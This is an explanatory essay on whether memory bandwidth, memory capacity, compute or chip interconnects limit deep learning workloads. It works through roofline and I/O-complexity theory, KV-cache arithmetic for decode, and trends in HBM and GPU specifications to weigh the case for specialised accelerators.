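# Do compute and memory bandwidth limit deep learning, and are specialised accelerators the remedy?

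## What it means for hardware to limit deep learning

In deep learning, a program learns from examples by adjusting the numbers inside a neural network, called weights. A large language model, which produces text one fragment (a "token") at a time, has billions of weights, and running or training it consists almost entirely of multiplying large matrices. Chip designers have increased the speed of that arithmetic faster than the speed at which numbers reach the arithmetic units, a gap known as the memory wall. Many engineers conclude that fetching data now limits the speed of deep learning, and some add that only custom chips can fix this.

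### Inside the chip

A deep learning chip has two kinds of memory. Its main memory, DRAM, sits outside the processor and stores the model's weights. SRAM sits on the processor, beside the arithmetic units, and is much faster but much smaller. The largest SRAM cache on Nvidia's H100 chip holds 50 MB, according to *GPU Architecture*, a chapter from Baseten, a company that hosts AI models. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 GB, so the weights have to stream through the chip. *How to Think About TPUs*, from the Google DeepMind online textbook How To Scale Your Model, describes how the chip copies a block of weights and a block of inputs from main memory into SRAM, feeds them to a matrix unit and writes the result back while the next block is on its way. If that block arrives late, the matrix unit sits idle.

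Four quantities describe how well hardware runs deep learning. FLOP/s is the number of floating-point operations (additions or multiplications) per second. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that the chip can read from or write to its main memory, and memory capacity is the number of bytes that main memory can hold. Latency is the delay before a result arrives, such as the first byte of a memory read or the next word on a user's screen. The H100 peaks at about 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and reads 3.35 TB/s, according to How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*. At those rates, it can do nearly 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. The number of floating-point operations a program does per byte moved is its arithmetic intensity. A program whose arithmetic intensity is below that threshold is memory-bound, meaning that memory bandwidth limits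 its speed, and one above it is compute-bound.

The main memory on these chips is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked DRAM dies placed beside the processor in the same package. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, compare a current HBM4 stack, with 48 GB and 1,638 GB/s, with a module of ordinary server memory, with 64 GB and 51 GB/s. The HBM stack delivers about 32 times as much data per second, but both take between 10 and 100 nanoseconds to begin a read.

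Large models do not fit on one chip, so data must also travel over the links between chips (the interconnect), which are even slower than memory. On Google's TPU v5p chip, one link carries about a twenty-fifth as much data per second as the chip's HBM.

A GPU, or graphics processor, is a chip with many programmable cores, 132 of them on an H100. A specialised accelerator, also called an ASIC, is a chip built for a narrow class of computations. The best-known example is Google's TPU (tensor processing unit), which has a fixed grid of multipliers through which numbers flow in lockstep, and little control circuitry. Horace He (2022) points out in *Making Deep Learning Go Brrrr From First Principles* that Nvidia's A100 reaches 312 trillion FLOP/s on matrix multiplication and 19.5 trillion on anything else. A modern GPU therefore already contains a matrix accelerator, though it is still more general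 than a TPU.

### What each kind of work has to move

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a large corpus. At each step, the program runs thousands of tokens through the network, compares the predictions with the real text, works backwards to find how each weight should change, and updates the weights. Each weight fetched from memory is used for every token in the batch, so the chip does a lot of arithmetic per byte, and pretraining tends to be compute-bound within each chip. It also needs a lot of memory. For a model with 13 billion weights, How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* puts the weights at about 40 GB, the running averages that steer the updates at 100 GB, and the intermediate results saved for the backward pass at around 2.5 TB. Many chips share this load and exchange data over the links between them.

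Running a trained model has two phases. In the first, prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once. A thousand-token prompt uses each weight a thousand times, so prefill is much like training. On Google's TPU v5e, prefill should be compute-bound for any prompt longer than about 240 tokens.

In decode, the model produces its answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on the one before. For every token, the chip must read all the weights again, along with a record of the conversation so far, called the KV cache. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token draws on earlier ones through an operation called attention. The model computes for every token a key, which later tokens use to judge its relevance, and a value, which is the information they take from it. Neither changes afterwards, so the program stores both in the KV cache and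 reads them back at each step.

For a single user, decode does one multiplication and one addition with each two-byte weight, or one operation per byte read, on a chip that could do 300. According to *How To Scale Your Model*, a model of 200 billion weights spread over 32 TPU v4p chips needs about 10 milliseconds to read its weights once, and extra FLOP/s would not produce a token any sooner. Serving many users together helps, because one pass over the weights then yields a token for each of them. It does not reduce the reading of KV caches, since each user has a separate one, as imec's *What is your GPU waiting for?* explains. For Llama 2 13B, an older model with an unusually large cache, one conversation of 8,192 tokens takes 6.7 GB, against 26 GB for the weights. Sixteen such conversations and the weights need about 133 GB, which already exceeds the 128 GB on eight TPU v5e chips, and the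 same system would need 240 conversations to be compute-bound in its matrix layers. Limited memory capacity can thus keep a program memory-bound by keeping its batch small.

Reinforcement learning combines all of these. The model generates answers to a batch of problems (the rollout), a grader scores them, a training step adjusts the weights, and the system copies the new weights to the chips that generate. Rollout is mostly decode and takes much of the time, though the share depends on the set-up. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) puts it at 49% to 58% of each step for a 32-billion-weight model replaying traffic from a Microsoft Azure service. *Seer* (2025) reports 63% to 87% on three production workloads, and *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% to over 95%, rising with the length of the answers. Memory bandwidth does not account for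 all of this time. Both 2025 papers attribute part of it to answers of unequal length, because most chips sit idle until the longest answer is done. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes the time to copy the weights as growing almost in proportion to model size and falling as the connection's bandwidth increases.

### Four claims

When people say that memory limits deep learning, they may mean any of the following.

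1. A given program on a given chip is memory-bound.
2. One component limits the world's supply of AI hardware.
3. AI capabilities would advance faster with more or better hardware.
4. Custom chips are necessary to remove the limit.

Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, cite a shortage of HBM that began in 2025 as a strong signal that memory has become "the binding constraint both economically and technically". The International Energy Agency expects the shortage to last at least through 2027. The shortage is evidence of an economic constraint, but only weak evidence of a technical one. Buyers may want more HBM per chip because decode is memory-bound, but a shortage would also occur if orders for chips had grown faster than HBM production, even if every chip were used only for compute-bound training.

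Claim 1 can be true of a laboratory's program while claim 3 is, for practical purposes, false of its research. Suppose a laboratory improves its model by generating answers, sending them to human experts for grading and learning from the grades. Generation takes half a day and is purely memory-bound, and grading takes ten days. Chips with twice the memory bandwidth would cut the cycle from 10.5 days to 10.25, so the laboratory would complete about 2% more cycles in a year.

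Suppose researchers at a second laboratory learn by training trial models. Each trial is compute-bound and occupies the chips for 20 days, and the staff then need one day to read the result and plan the next trial. Doubling the memory bandwidth would not speed up the trials, so claim 1 is false for this laboratory. Doubling the number of chips would shorten the cycle from 21 days to 11 if the work divides cleanly among them, which would nearly double the number of trials the laboratory could run in a given time. Claim 3 is then true for this laboratory, provided that more trials lead to better models, which is a harder question.

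### The marginal test

The two laboratories differ in how their output changes when one input grows. The binding constraint can therefore be defined as the input whose increase, with everything else fixed, would raise output most. A laboratory can find it by doubling each input in turn, holding the others fixed, and comparing the gains.

Economists use the same idea. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) decide which reform a poor country should attempt first by ranking the obstacles to growth by the gain in welfare from relaxing each one slightly. They warn against attacking the largest distortion instead, because abolishing even a very heavy tax on foreign borrowing will do almost nothing if firms see little worth investing in. The equivalent mistake with chips is to see arithmetic units working at a few percent of their peak and infer that fixing this must matter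 a great deal. Low utilisation shows that arithmetic is not the constraint on that program. Separate measurements are needed to find how much anyone would gain from faster memory and whether that gain would reach anything they care about.

An operator cannot double the memory bandwidth of an installed chip, but can slow its arithmetic without slowing its memory. Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, did this on an Nvidia H200 with models of about 4 billion weights. Raising the core clock from 1,590 to 1,980 MHz changed decode speed by less than 0.1% in the median case. Dropping it to 780 MHz reduced speed by about 1% or less in nearly every run of 1,000 output tokens. Arithmetic was clearly not limiting speed, but memory was not necessarily the only limit. In those runs, the chip was executing operations less than half of the time and otherwise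 sat idle while the host computer launched the next one. Even with infinitely fast arithmetic, doubling the bandwidth would at most halve the busy time and leave the gaps, so speed would rise by at most a third. Horace He calls this third limit overhead, and it affects small models most.

A clock test can also show a suspiciously small slowdown. Maliakel, Ilager and Brandic (2025), in *Characterizing LLM Inference Energy-Performance Tradeoffs across Workloads and GPU Scaling*, cut the clock of another Nvidia GPU from 2,842 to 180 MHz and saw total time rise by only 1% to 6%. Decode took 77% to 91% of that time. If the remainder was prefill and prefill was compute-bound, as the paper assumes, a clock sixteen times slower should have more than doubled the total. Either arithmetic limited neither phase, which is plausible with prompts averaging at most a few hundred tokens and batches of eight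 or fewer, or the chip did not run at the requested speed.

A measurement of which resource limits a program also holds only near the conditions in which it was made. In *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (2025), the same decode workload is compute-bound at clock speeds up to 400 MHz and memory-bound from 600 MHz. On the H200, long answers in large batches made decode sensitive to clock speed again, and a tight power limit then cut speed by up to 44%. Doubling one resource can make another the limit, so the speedup is often less than twofold, and doubling the same resource again may bring no further gain.

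Each of the four claims needs its own version of the test, because the output differs.

For the first claim, output means tokens or training steps per second on one chip. Counting FLOPs and bytes gives a theoretical prediction of that output, and profiling measures where the time goes. Tests that change clock speeds, and software that moves fewer bytes, come closest to a direct experiment. Trends in chip specifications suggest whether more programs will become memory-bound, but they cannot show that any particular program is.

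For the second, the output is the number of working accelerators produced in a year, and the inputs include HBM stacks, advanced packaging, processor wafers and electric power. Evidence of what limits output comes from prices, delivery times and order books, not from profiles of running models, however uneven those profiles are.

The third claim concerns progress in what AI systems can do. It is the hardest to test, because nobody can double the world's hardware while holding its researchers, data and ideas fixed. The available substitutes are histories that try to divide past gains between hardware and better algorithms, and episodes such as export controls, in which some laboratories lost access to chips that others kept. Both leave plenty of room for dispute about what else changed at the same time.

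The fourth claim compares remedies, and the word "necessary" makes it the strongest of the four. A custom chip that beats a GPU on cost or energy shows that custom chips are useful. They would be necessary only if larger batches, smaller KV caches, better software and GPUs with more HBM were all insufficient. Custom chips also face memory limits. TPUs depend on HBM, as GPUs do, and Ma and Patterson (who work at Google, the TPU's designer) recount that Cerebras and Groq filled their chips with SRAM to avoid external memory, but both had to add DRAM later, when language models outgrew the SRAM. Patel and Singh emphasise memory but find no single architecture best across workloads. They judge custom chips best for stable, high-volume work and GPUs still the main hardware for training.

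## What the roofline model and data-movement theory predict

Anyone who knows how many operations a program does and how many bytes it moves can work out a speed that it will never exceed, without running it. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, turned this idea into a one-line model:

attainable FLOP/s = min(peak FLOP/s, arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

The arithmetic takes at least the number of FLOPs divided by the chip's peak FLOP/s. Moving the data takes at least the number of bytes divided by the memory bandwidth. A chip can do both at once, so the program takes at least the longer of the two times. On a graph of speed against arithmetic intensity, the maximum speed rises while bandwidth limits it, then stays flat at peak FLOP/s, forming the shape of a roof. The corner, called the ridge point, is the lowest arithmetic intensity at which a program can reach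 the chip's full speed, and it equals peak FLOP/s divided by memory bandwidth.

Williams and colleagues illustrate this with two AMD processors that fit the same socket. The newer one had just over four times the peak arithmetic speed but the same memory bandwidth, so the ridge point rose from about 1 FLOP per byte to 4.4. A program that did less than 1 FLOP per byte gained nothing from the upgrade. They also tuned four scientific programs on each of four machines, and all 16 results stayed under the predicted limits. On an Intel Xeon, multiplying a sparse matrix by a vector reached 2.8 billion FLOP/s, under 4% of the chip's peak. That was almost as fast as the roofline allowed, because the program did a quarter of a FLOP per byte and was moving 11.1 of a possible 11.2 GB/s.

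At the speeds given earlier, the H100's ridge point is far higher, at about 295 FLOPs per byte. NVIDIA advertises twice the arithmetic speed used here, but its figure assumes sparsity, meaning that many matrix entries are zero and the chip skips them. According to a footnote in the datasheet, NVIDIA (2024), the speed for ordinary matrices is half the advertised figure. In 8-bit arithmetic, the peak speed and the ridge point both double.

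### Why prefill and decode differ

In most of its steps, a language model multiplies a table of m tokens, each represented by k numbers, by a weight matrix with k rows and n columns. Each of the m × n results takes k multiplications and about as many additions, so the whole product takes 2mkn FLOPs. If every number crosses between main memory and the chip once, at b bytes each, the traffic is b(mk + kn + mn) bytes. Dividing one by the other gives

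arithmetic intensity = 2 / [b × (1/m + 1/k + 1/n)]

Multiplying two square matrices of side N takes 2N/(3b) operations per byte moved, where b is the number of bytes per matrix entry, or N/3 with 16-bit numbers. This ratio rises with N because the arithmetic grows as N³ and the data as N². On an H100, the multiplication becomes compute-bound when N reaches roughly 890.

Multiplying a single vector by a matrix is the case m = 1, where the intensity is just under 2/b. That is 1 FLOP per byte with 16-bit weights and 2 with 8-bit weights. A bigger weight matrix does not raise this limit, because for any k and n the intensity stays below 2m/b, where m is the number of tokens that pass through the weights together.

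The number of tokens that go through each weight matrix at once is the prompt length times the batch size in prefill, and the batch size alone in decode. In *Sangam*, Kiyawat, Fan and colleagues (2025) calculate the intensities for Llama 2 7B with eight users and 128-token prompts. In prefill, 1,024 tokens go through at once, and the multiplications by weights do 683 to 799 FLOPs per byte, well above the H100's ridge point. In decode, eight tokens go through at once, and the same multiplications do 8 FLOPs per byte.

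Attention needs separate treatment because it multiplies tokens by other tokens, not by weights. The model divides attention into parallel "heads", each of which uses a short list of numbers per token (128 in Llama 2 7B). To score how relevant each token is to the others, a head multiplies a c × 128 table by a 128 × c table, where c is the length of the prompt. Because one dimension is always 128, the intensity with 16-bit numbers stays below 128 however long the prompt is. Kiyawat and colleagues therefore place prefill attention in the memory-bound region of the H100 even for prompts of 2,048 tokens.

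That calculation assumes that the program writes the table of scores to main memory and reads it back for the next step. A program can instead keep each piece of the table on the chip and use it immediately. Only the queries, keys, values and results move between the chip and main memory, and the same formula gives an intensity of about c/2, or 1,024 for a 2,048-token prompt. On the same chip and with identical results, prefill attention is memory-bound with the first program and compute-bound with the second.

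Decode for a single user cannot avoid the memory limit this way. *RooflineBench* (Bi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives the same 2/b by comparing the time for arithmetic with the time for reading memory. It also gives ridge points of about 9 to 38 FLOPs per byte for five small devices, ranging from a Raspberry Pi 5 to a desktop graphics card. These are far lower than the H100's, but still high enough to make 16-bit decode for one user heavily memory-bound on all five.

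### The size of the KV cache

Besides the weights, decode reads the KV cache. Patel and Singh give its size for one user as

cache bytes = 2 × L × h × d × c × b

where L is the number of layers, h the number of key-value heads in each layer, d the numbers per head, c the tokens in the conversation so far and b the bytes per number. The 2 is there because each head stores both a key and a value. For a model shaped like Llama 3 70B, with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head, a 16-bit cache takes 327,680 bytes per token, or about 1.3 GB at 4,096 tokens.

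The formula does not include the total number of weights. Llama 2 7B, with a tenth of the weights, needs a larger cache, 2.1 GB at the same length, because it has 32 key-value heads per layer. Designers gave later models fewer key-value heads partly to shrink this cache.

Users in a batch share each reading of the weights but not their caches, so for each token it produces the chip must read

bytes per token = weight bytes / batch size + cache bytes per user

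A larger batch shrinks the first term towards zero and leaves the second unchanged.

### A 70-billion-weight model on one H100

At 16 bits, this model's weights would take 140 GB, more than the H100's 80 GB. At 8 bits they take 70 GB, leaving 10 GB for caches. The calculation below ignores any other use of memory and counts only the arithmetic done with the weights, which is 140 billion FLOPs per token.

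For one user with a short conversation, reading 70 GB at 3.35 TB/s takes 20.9 milliseconds, which limits output to about 48 tokens per second. The arithmetic for one token would take 0.14 milliseconds at peak speed, so reading takes about 150 times as long as calculating, and the chip uses 0.7% of its peak.

Prefill on the same chip is limited by arithmetic speed rather than memory bandwidth. A 4,096-token prompt needs 573 trillion FLOPs, which take 0.58 seconds at peak speed, while reading the weights once from memory takes 0.02 seconds. Decoding a 500-token answer then takes at least 10.7 seconds. Doubling the arithmetic speed would save about 0.3 seconds, while doubling the bandwidth would save more than 5 seconds.

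Serving more users at once raises the chip's output until their caches fill the memory. Seven caches of 4,096 tokens fit. Each step then reads the weights and all seven caches, 79.4 GB in total, so the chip can take about 42 steps per second and produce about 295 tokens per second across all users, or 4% of peak. The 295 matches the ridge point only by coincidence. The same arithmetic gives the following upper limits for other lengths.

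| Tokens of context per user | Users that fit | Tokens/s per user | Tokens/s in total | Share of peak FLOP/s | Tokens/s in total with unlimited memory capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 29 | 42 | 1,218 | 17% | 7,070 |
| 4,096 | 7 | 42 | 295 | 4% | 2,500 |
| 16,384 | 1 | 44 | 44 | 0.6% | 620 |
| 32,768 | 0 | none | none | none | 310 |

In the last column, batch size is unlimited and bandwidth is still 3.35 TB/s. The time per token spent reading the weights then becomes negligible, and each token requires reading only one cache. In the 0.14 milliseconds that the arithmetic for a token takes, the chip can read 474 MB, the size of the cache for a conversation of about 1,450 tokens. Decode is compute-bound for shorter conversations if the batch is large enough, as in the first row, but memory-bound for longer ones at any batch size. Including attention's arithmetic on the cache raises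 the crossover only slightly, to about 1,490 tokens.

Patel and Singh state the point more broadly: attention in decode stays memory-bound whatever the batch size. That holds for the attention step, but not for decode as a whole when conversations are short. Nor does it make bandwidth the only thing worth increasing. Take the case of seven users with 4,096 tokens each and double one resource at a time:

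- Doubling peak FLOP/s changes nothing.
- Doubling the bandwidth doubles both the total, to 590 tokens per second, and the speed each user sees.
- Doubling the memory capacity to 160 GB makes room for 67 users and raises the total to about 1,400 tokens per second, but each user's speed falls from 42 to 21.

An operator serving answers in bulk should therefore prioritise memory capacity, while one serving interactive users should prioritise bandwidth. The workload is "memory-bound" in both cases, but that term does not specify which property of the memory to improve.

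### Links between chips

Williams and colleagues point out that the sloping part of the roof can represent the bandwidth of an on-chip cache instead of main memory, and the same reasoning applies to any channel that carries data. A program running on several chips takes at least as long as the slowest of its arithmetic, its main-memory traffic and its traffic between chips.

An H100 has 900 GB/s of link bandwidth, or 450 GB/s in each direction. Dividing peak FLOP/s by the one-way figure gives a second ridge point, at about 2,200 FLOPs per byte sent. Suppose two chips share the multiplication described above, each holding half of the k rows of the weight matrix. Each chip does mkn FLOPs and computes a partial sum for each of the m × n results, which it must send to the other chip to be added up. The intensity over the link is therefore mkn / (b × mn) = k/b.

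The number of tokens cancels out. A larger batch spreads each read of the weights from memory over more tokens, but it also produces proportionally more results to send, so the FLOPs per byte sent over the link depend on the model's width, not the batch size. For a 70B model of Llama 3's shape, k is 8,192, which gives 4,096 FLOPs per byte at 16 bits, and the multiplication stays compute-bound. For Llama 2 7B, k is 4,096 in most of the matrices, which gives 2,048, just under the ridge point.

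Dividing the work further makes this worse. With eight chips, each does a quarter of the arithmetic it did with two but must send almost twice as much data, so the intensity falls to a seventh. In the 70B model, sending data over the link would then take nearly four times as long as the arithmetic. Programmers avoid much of this communication by dividing the matrices so that two or three multiplications share one exchange, but communication still grows relative to arithmetic whenever a fixed amount of work is spread over more chips.

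### How much on-chip memory matrix multiplication needs

The intensities so far assume that each number moves between main memory and the chip only once. For large matrices, this requires enough on-chip memory to hold each number until the program has finished with it. Hong and Kung (1981), in *I/O Complexity*, worked out the least traffic any program could achieve with a given amount of on-chip memory.

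They modelled a computer as a fast memory that holds S numbers and a slow memory of unlimited size. They drew the computation as a network in which each result depends on earlier ones, and treated running it as a game with pebbles. A red pebble marks a result held in fast memory, and a blue pebble marks one held in slow memory. The player can compute a result only when red pebbles cover everything it depends on, and can have at most S red pebbles in play. Each copy between the memories adds one penalty point.

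To find the minimum traffic, Hong and Kung divide any run of the game into phases that each copy S numbers. The arithmetic in one phase can use at most 2S numbers: the S already in fast memory and the S that arrive. They prove that, for the ordinary method of multiplying matrices, a phase can then contain at most about S√S multiplications. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications, so it needs at least about n³/(S√S) phases. Each phase copies S numbers, so the total traffic is at least of order n³/√S.

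Ballard, Demmel and colleagues, in *Minimizing Communication in Numerical Linear Algebra*, restate the bound as the number of arithmetic operations divided by the square root of the fast memory's size. They credit Irony, Toledo and Tiskin with extending it in 2004 to the data processors send one another.

A program can come very close to the minimum traffic. It keeps a √S × √S block of results on the chip and loads √S numbers from each input matrix at a time. Those 2√S numbers are enough for S multiplications and S additions, or √S FLOPs per number moved. Kwasniewski, Kabić and colleagues (2019) refined the order of operations to bring traffic within 0.03% of the minimum for a 10 MB fast memory.

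The bound leaves a wide margin on an H100. The chip's 50 MB cache holds 25 million 16-bit numbers, so a well-ordered multiplication of very large matrices could do about 5,000 FLOPs per number moved to or from memory, or 2,500 per byte. The ridge point is 295 FLOPs per byte, and a cache of less than 1 MB would be enough to reach it. Real programs fall short of the ideal because they don't control the cache perfectly and need room in it for other data. Still, the margin is one reason pretraining can stay compute-bound within a chip even though the weights are thousands of times larger than the cache.

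### Kung's balance rule

Kung (1985) asked how this margin changes as chips improve, in *Memory Requirements for Balanced Computer Architectures*. He called a processor balanced for a computation if the arithmetic and the data transfers take the same time. If its arithmetic becomes α times faster and its bandwidth stays the same, it will wait for data unless the program does α times as much arithmetic per number moved. For matrix multiplication, arithmetic per number moved grows with the square root of on-chip memory, so the memory must grow by a factor of α², which is 16 if arithmetic becomes four times faster.

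By this rule, the H100's arithmetic could become roughly eight times faster at the same bandwidth before 50 MB of memory became too little for large matrix multiplications. Kung shows that memory must grow faster for sorting and for the fast Fourier transform, which converts signals into frequencies. For these, the new memory size must be the old size raised to the power α, so doubling the arithmetic speed at the same bandwidth would require a processor with room for 1,000 numbers to have room for a million.

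He finds that no amount of on-chip memory restores the balance when multiplying a matrix by a vector. Each entry of the matrix is used in only one multiplication and one addition, so keeping it on the chip afterwards saves no later transfer within the same product. Single-user decode consists mostly of such products. Williams and colleagues saw a similar effect in their experiments, where three of the four programs already moved close to the least data possible and a larger cache would not have raised their intensity.

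Kung assumes that the matrix is much larger than the on-chip memory. If all the weights fit on the chip, decode does not have to fetch them from off-chip memory. Cerebras and Groq took this approach, using SRAM. Storing the 70B model at 8 bits this way would take as much SRAM as the caches of 1,400 H100s.

Kung also applied the rule to groups of processors. In a line of p processors where only the two at the ends exchange data with the outside, total arithmetic grows p times while outside bandwidth stays constant, so each processor needs p times as much memory. In a square grid of p × p processors, outside bandwidth grows with the length of the edges, and for matrix multiplication the memory per processor can stay the same. This favours grids over lines for the arithmetic units inside a chip. The result applies less directly to groups of modern accelerators, because each one has its own HBM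 and does not depend on its neighbours for all of its data.

Hong and Kung showed in 1981 that a special-purpose device with room for S numbers can speed up ordinary matrix multiplication by at most a factor of order √S, however fast its arithmetic is, because it must still wait for data transfers. The bound applies equally to TPUs and GPUs. A designer can raise the maximum speed by adding bandwidth or on-chip memory, but not by adding arithmetic units.

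### Where the theory stops

A roofline is an upper limit, and many programs run well below it. Williams and colleagues added lower ceilings to show the limit when a program lacks particular optimisations. On one of the AMD processors, the limit of 17.6 billion FLOP/s fell to 8.8 billion if additions and multiplications were out of balance, and to 2.2 billion if the program also did not use the chip's parallel instructions. Their fast Fourier transform on a Sun processor was compute-bound according to the roofline but reached less than half of peak performance.

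Matrix multiplications on an H100 also fall short of the roofline. Kiyawat and colleagues report around 25% of peak when fewer than 128 rows are processed together, while the roofline would allow up to about 43% as the number of rows approaches 128. A real system should therefore produce fewer than the 295 tokens per second calculated in the 70B example, but the formula cannot predict how many fewer.

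A chip's roofline is the same for every program, but the limit it sets depends on the program's arithmetic intensity, so each limit applies to only one algorithm, as the two ways of computing prefill attention show. Storing the weights at 4 bits, for instance, would halve the bytes read for them and nearly double the single-user limit. The Hong–Kung bound covers every order of operations for ordinary matrix multiplication. It does not cover methods that need fewer than n³ multiplications, or a different model that gives equally good answers with less arithmetic.

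The roofline formula has no term for latency. Williams and colleagues answer that their ceilings account for it, because a program that requests data too late to hide the delay achieves less bandwidth and so has a lower ceiling. Their answer works well for reading weights, since the program knows long in advance which ones come next, but less well for communication between chips in decode, where each layer needs the previous layer's result.

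If the 70B model runs on eight chips that exchange results twice per layer, they do so 160 times for every token. The messages are tiny, but an assumed fixed delay of 10 microseconds per exchange would add 1.6 milliseconds per token to the 2.6 milliseconds needed to read the weights, which are now divided among the eight chips. The formula omits these delays, as well as the launch delays that left the H200 idle in the clock-speed tests.

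The roofline model also leaves out prices. An H100 that uses 4% of its arithmetic capacity could still be the cheapest source of tokens if arithmetic units are cheap and HBM is expensive. The answer depends on the prices of the parts and on the chip's other work, such as prefill, which needs the arithmetic. A limit in tokens per second applies equally to tokens that train a better model and tokens that nobody reads, so it cannot show whether better memory would speed up AI research.

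## How fast arithmetic, memory and chip links have improved

A roofline describes one chip. Whether more programs become memory-bound from one generation to the next depends on how fast peak arithmetic speed improves relative to memory bandwidth. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) traces concern about slow memory back to 1990, when Ousterhout concluded from tests of operating systems that memory bandwidth was not keeping up with processor speed. In 1995, William Wulf and Sally McKee made the argument general and coined the term "memory wall".

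Wulf and McKee considered a processor that finds some of its data in a fast cache and fetches the rest from DRAM. If a fraction h of its requests find their data in the cache, then

average access time = h × cache time + (1 − h) × DRAM time

Suppose that a processor can use one item of data per clock cycle and that 20% of its data comes from DRAM. If a DRAM fetch takes more than five cycles, these fetches alone average more than one cycle per item, and the processor has to wait however fast its arithmetic is. If the processor's clock speed then doubles and DRAM stays the same, a five-cycle fetch becomes a ten-cycle fetch, and the processor has to wait whenever more than 10% of its data comes from DRAM. At 100 cycles per fetch, the limit is 1%.

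DRAM also gets faster exponentially, but at a lower rate than processors, so the number of processor cycles per fetch grows exponentially. Any program that fetches a fixed share of its data from DRAM must eventually be limited by memory speed.

A program can avoid being limited by memory if it fetches a smaller share of its data from memory as processors improve. By Kung's balance rule, large matrix multiplications can do this if the cache grows, but the matrix-vector products used in decoding for a single user cannot. The formula also includes the delay of each fetch, but delay matters less than bandwidth for reading model weights, and the trend studies focus on bandwidth.

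### Three estimates of the gap

Gholami and colleagues fitted regression lines to the specifications of server hardware. Peak FLOP/s grew 3.0× every two years, DRAM bandwidth 1.6× and interconnect bandwidth 1.4×. Over 20 years, these rates produce increases of about 60,000×, 100× and 30×. Their baseline for arithmetic is the R10000, the processor used in 1998 to report the computing requirements for training LeNet-5, an early neural network. The series therefore runs from general-purpose processors to chips built around matrix multiplication.

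*Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), by the research organisation Epoch AI, covers a narrower group of 47 accelerators from 2010 to 2023 that researchers had used in notable machine learning experiments. Peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic doubled every 2.3 years (90% interval 2.1 to 2.6), and memory bandwidth doubled about every 4.1 years (interval roughly 3 to 5). Ma and Patterson report that the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80× between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17×.

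The last column below converts each pair into the time the ridge point takes to double.

| Study | Number format | Arithmetic, per two years | Memory bandwidth, per two years | Ridge point doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gholami and colleagues | changes over time | 3.0× | 1.6× | 2.2 years |
| Epoch AI | 32-bit | 1.8× | 1.4× | 5.2 years |
| Ma and Patterson | 64-bit | 2.4× | 1.8× | 4.5 years |

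All three find that arithmetic improved faster, but they differ considerably on how much faster, and number formats explain much of the difference. Gholami and colleagues credit the switch from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic with a gain of more than 10×. Removing a factor of ten reduces their 60,000× to 6,000×, or 2.4× every two years, which matches Ma and Patterson's rate. The ridge point then doubles every 3.4 years. Epoch's 32-bit trend understates the improvement because it leaves out the matrix units, which do most of the arithmetic on a modern chip.

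Gholami and colleagues also compare chips with the models that people wanted to run. Between 2018 and 2022, the largest transformers grew 410× every two years, while the memory on a single GPU grew 2×. (Epoch's estimate for memory capacity is slower, a doubling every four years.) The computation needed to train those models grew 750× every two years, while peak speed grew 3×. Demand therefore outgrew both memory and peak speed by a factor of at least 200 every two years, which helps explain why laboratories began training on thousands of chips but does not show that memory was the main limit.

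### HBM generations and the ridge point

Since the mid-2010s, the fastest accelerators have used HBM. Ma and Patterson list the highest speed and capacity of each generation, along with the Nvidia GPU that used it.

| Generation | Year | Gigabits/s per pin | Pins | GB/s per stack | GiB per stack | Nvidia GPU and stacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 1.0 | 1,024 | 128 | 4 | none |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 2.4 | 1,024 | 307 | 8 | V100, 4 |
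| HBM2E | 2019 | 3.6 | 1,024 | 461 | 24 | A100, 5 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 6.4 | 1,024 | 819 | 24 | H100, 5 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 9.8 | 1,024 | 1,254 | 48 | B100, 8 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 8.0 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 64 | Rubin R100, 8 |

The bandwidth of an HBM stack rose 16× in 13 years, doubling every three and a quarter years. Pins became eight times faster, and HBM4 has twice as many of them. Capacity also rose 16×, because a stack can hold four times as many dies and each die holds four times as much. Ma and Patterson expect die capacity to grow more slowly. Capacity per DRAM die used to quadruple every three to six years, but the quadrupling that began with the 8-gigabit dies of 2014 will take more than ten years.

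A GPU's memory bandwidth also depends on how many memory stacks sit beside the processor and how fast the manufacturer runs them. Five HBM3 stacks could supply the H100 with 4.1 TB/s, but the chip shipped with 3.35 TB/s. The H200 pairs the H100's processor with faster memory. *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, by the chip research and benchmarking firm SemiAnalysis, lists 4.8 TB/s for the H200 and 8 TB/s for the B200, which belongs to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. The table below gives the ridge points in 16-bit arithmetic.

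| GPU | 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Ridge point (FLOPs per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 312 | at most 2.3 | at least 135 |
| H100 (2022) | 989 | 3.35 | 295 |
| H200 (2024) | 989 | 4.8 | 206 |
| B200 (2024) | 2,250 | 8 | 281 |

The A100's bandwidth is the maximum for five HBM2E stacks. SemiAnalysis puts the B200's 4-bit speed at 9,000 trillion operations per second. The 16-bit figure of 2,250 is based on the assumption that speed halves each time the number of bits doubles, as it does on the H100 between 8 and 16 bits. Google's TPU v5e has a 16-bit ridge point of about 240, close to that of the GPUs of its time, and its prefill becomes compute-bound at about 240 tokens.

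At this fixed number format, the ridge point rose steeply between the A100 and the H100 and then stopped rising. If it had kept rising at the rates in the three studies, it would have been between 400 and 600 when the B200 shipped at the end of 2024. But Nvidia gave the B200 eight stacks of faster memory, compared with the H100's five. The ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth is therefore partly a design decision, and designers can hold it down by spending more of the budget on HBM. Gholami and colleagues recommend a similar trade, giving up some peak arithmetic speed for better balance.

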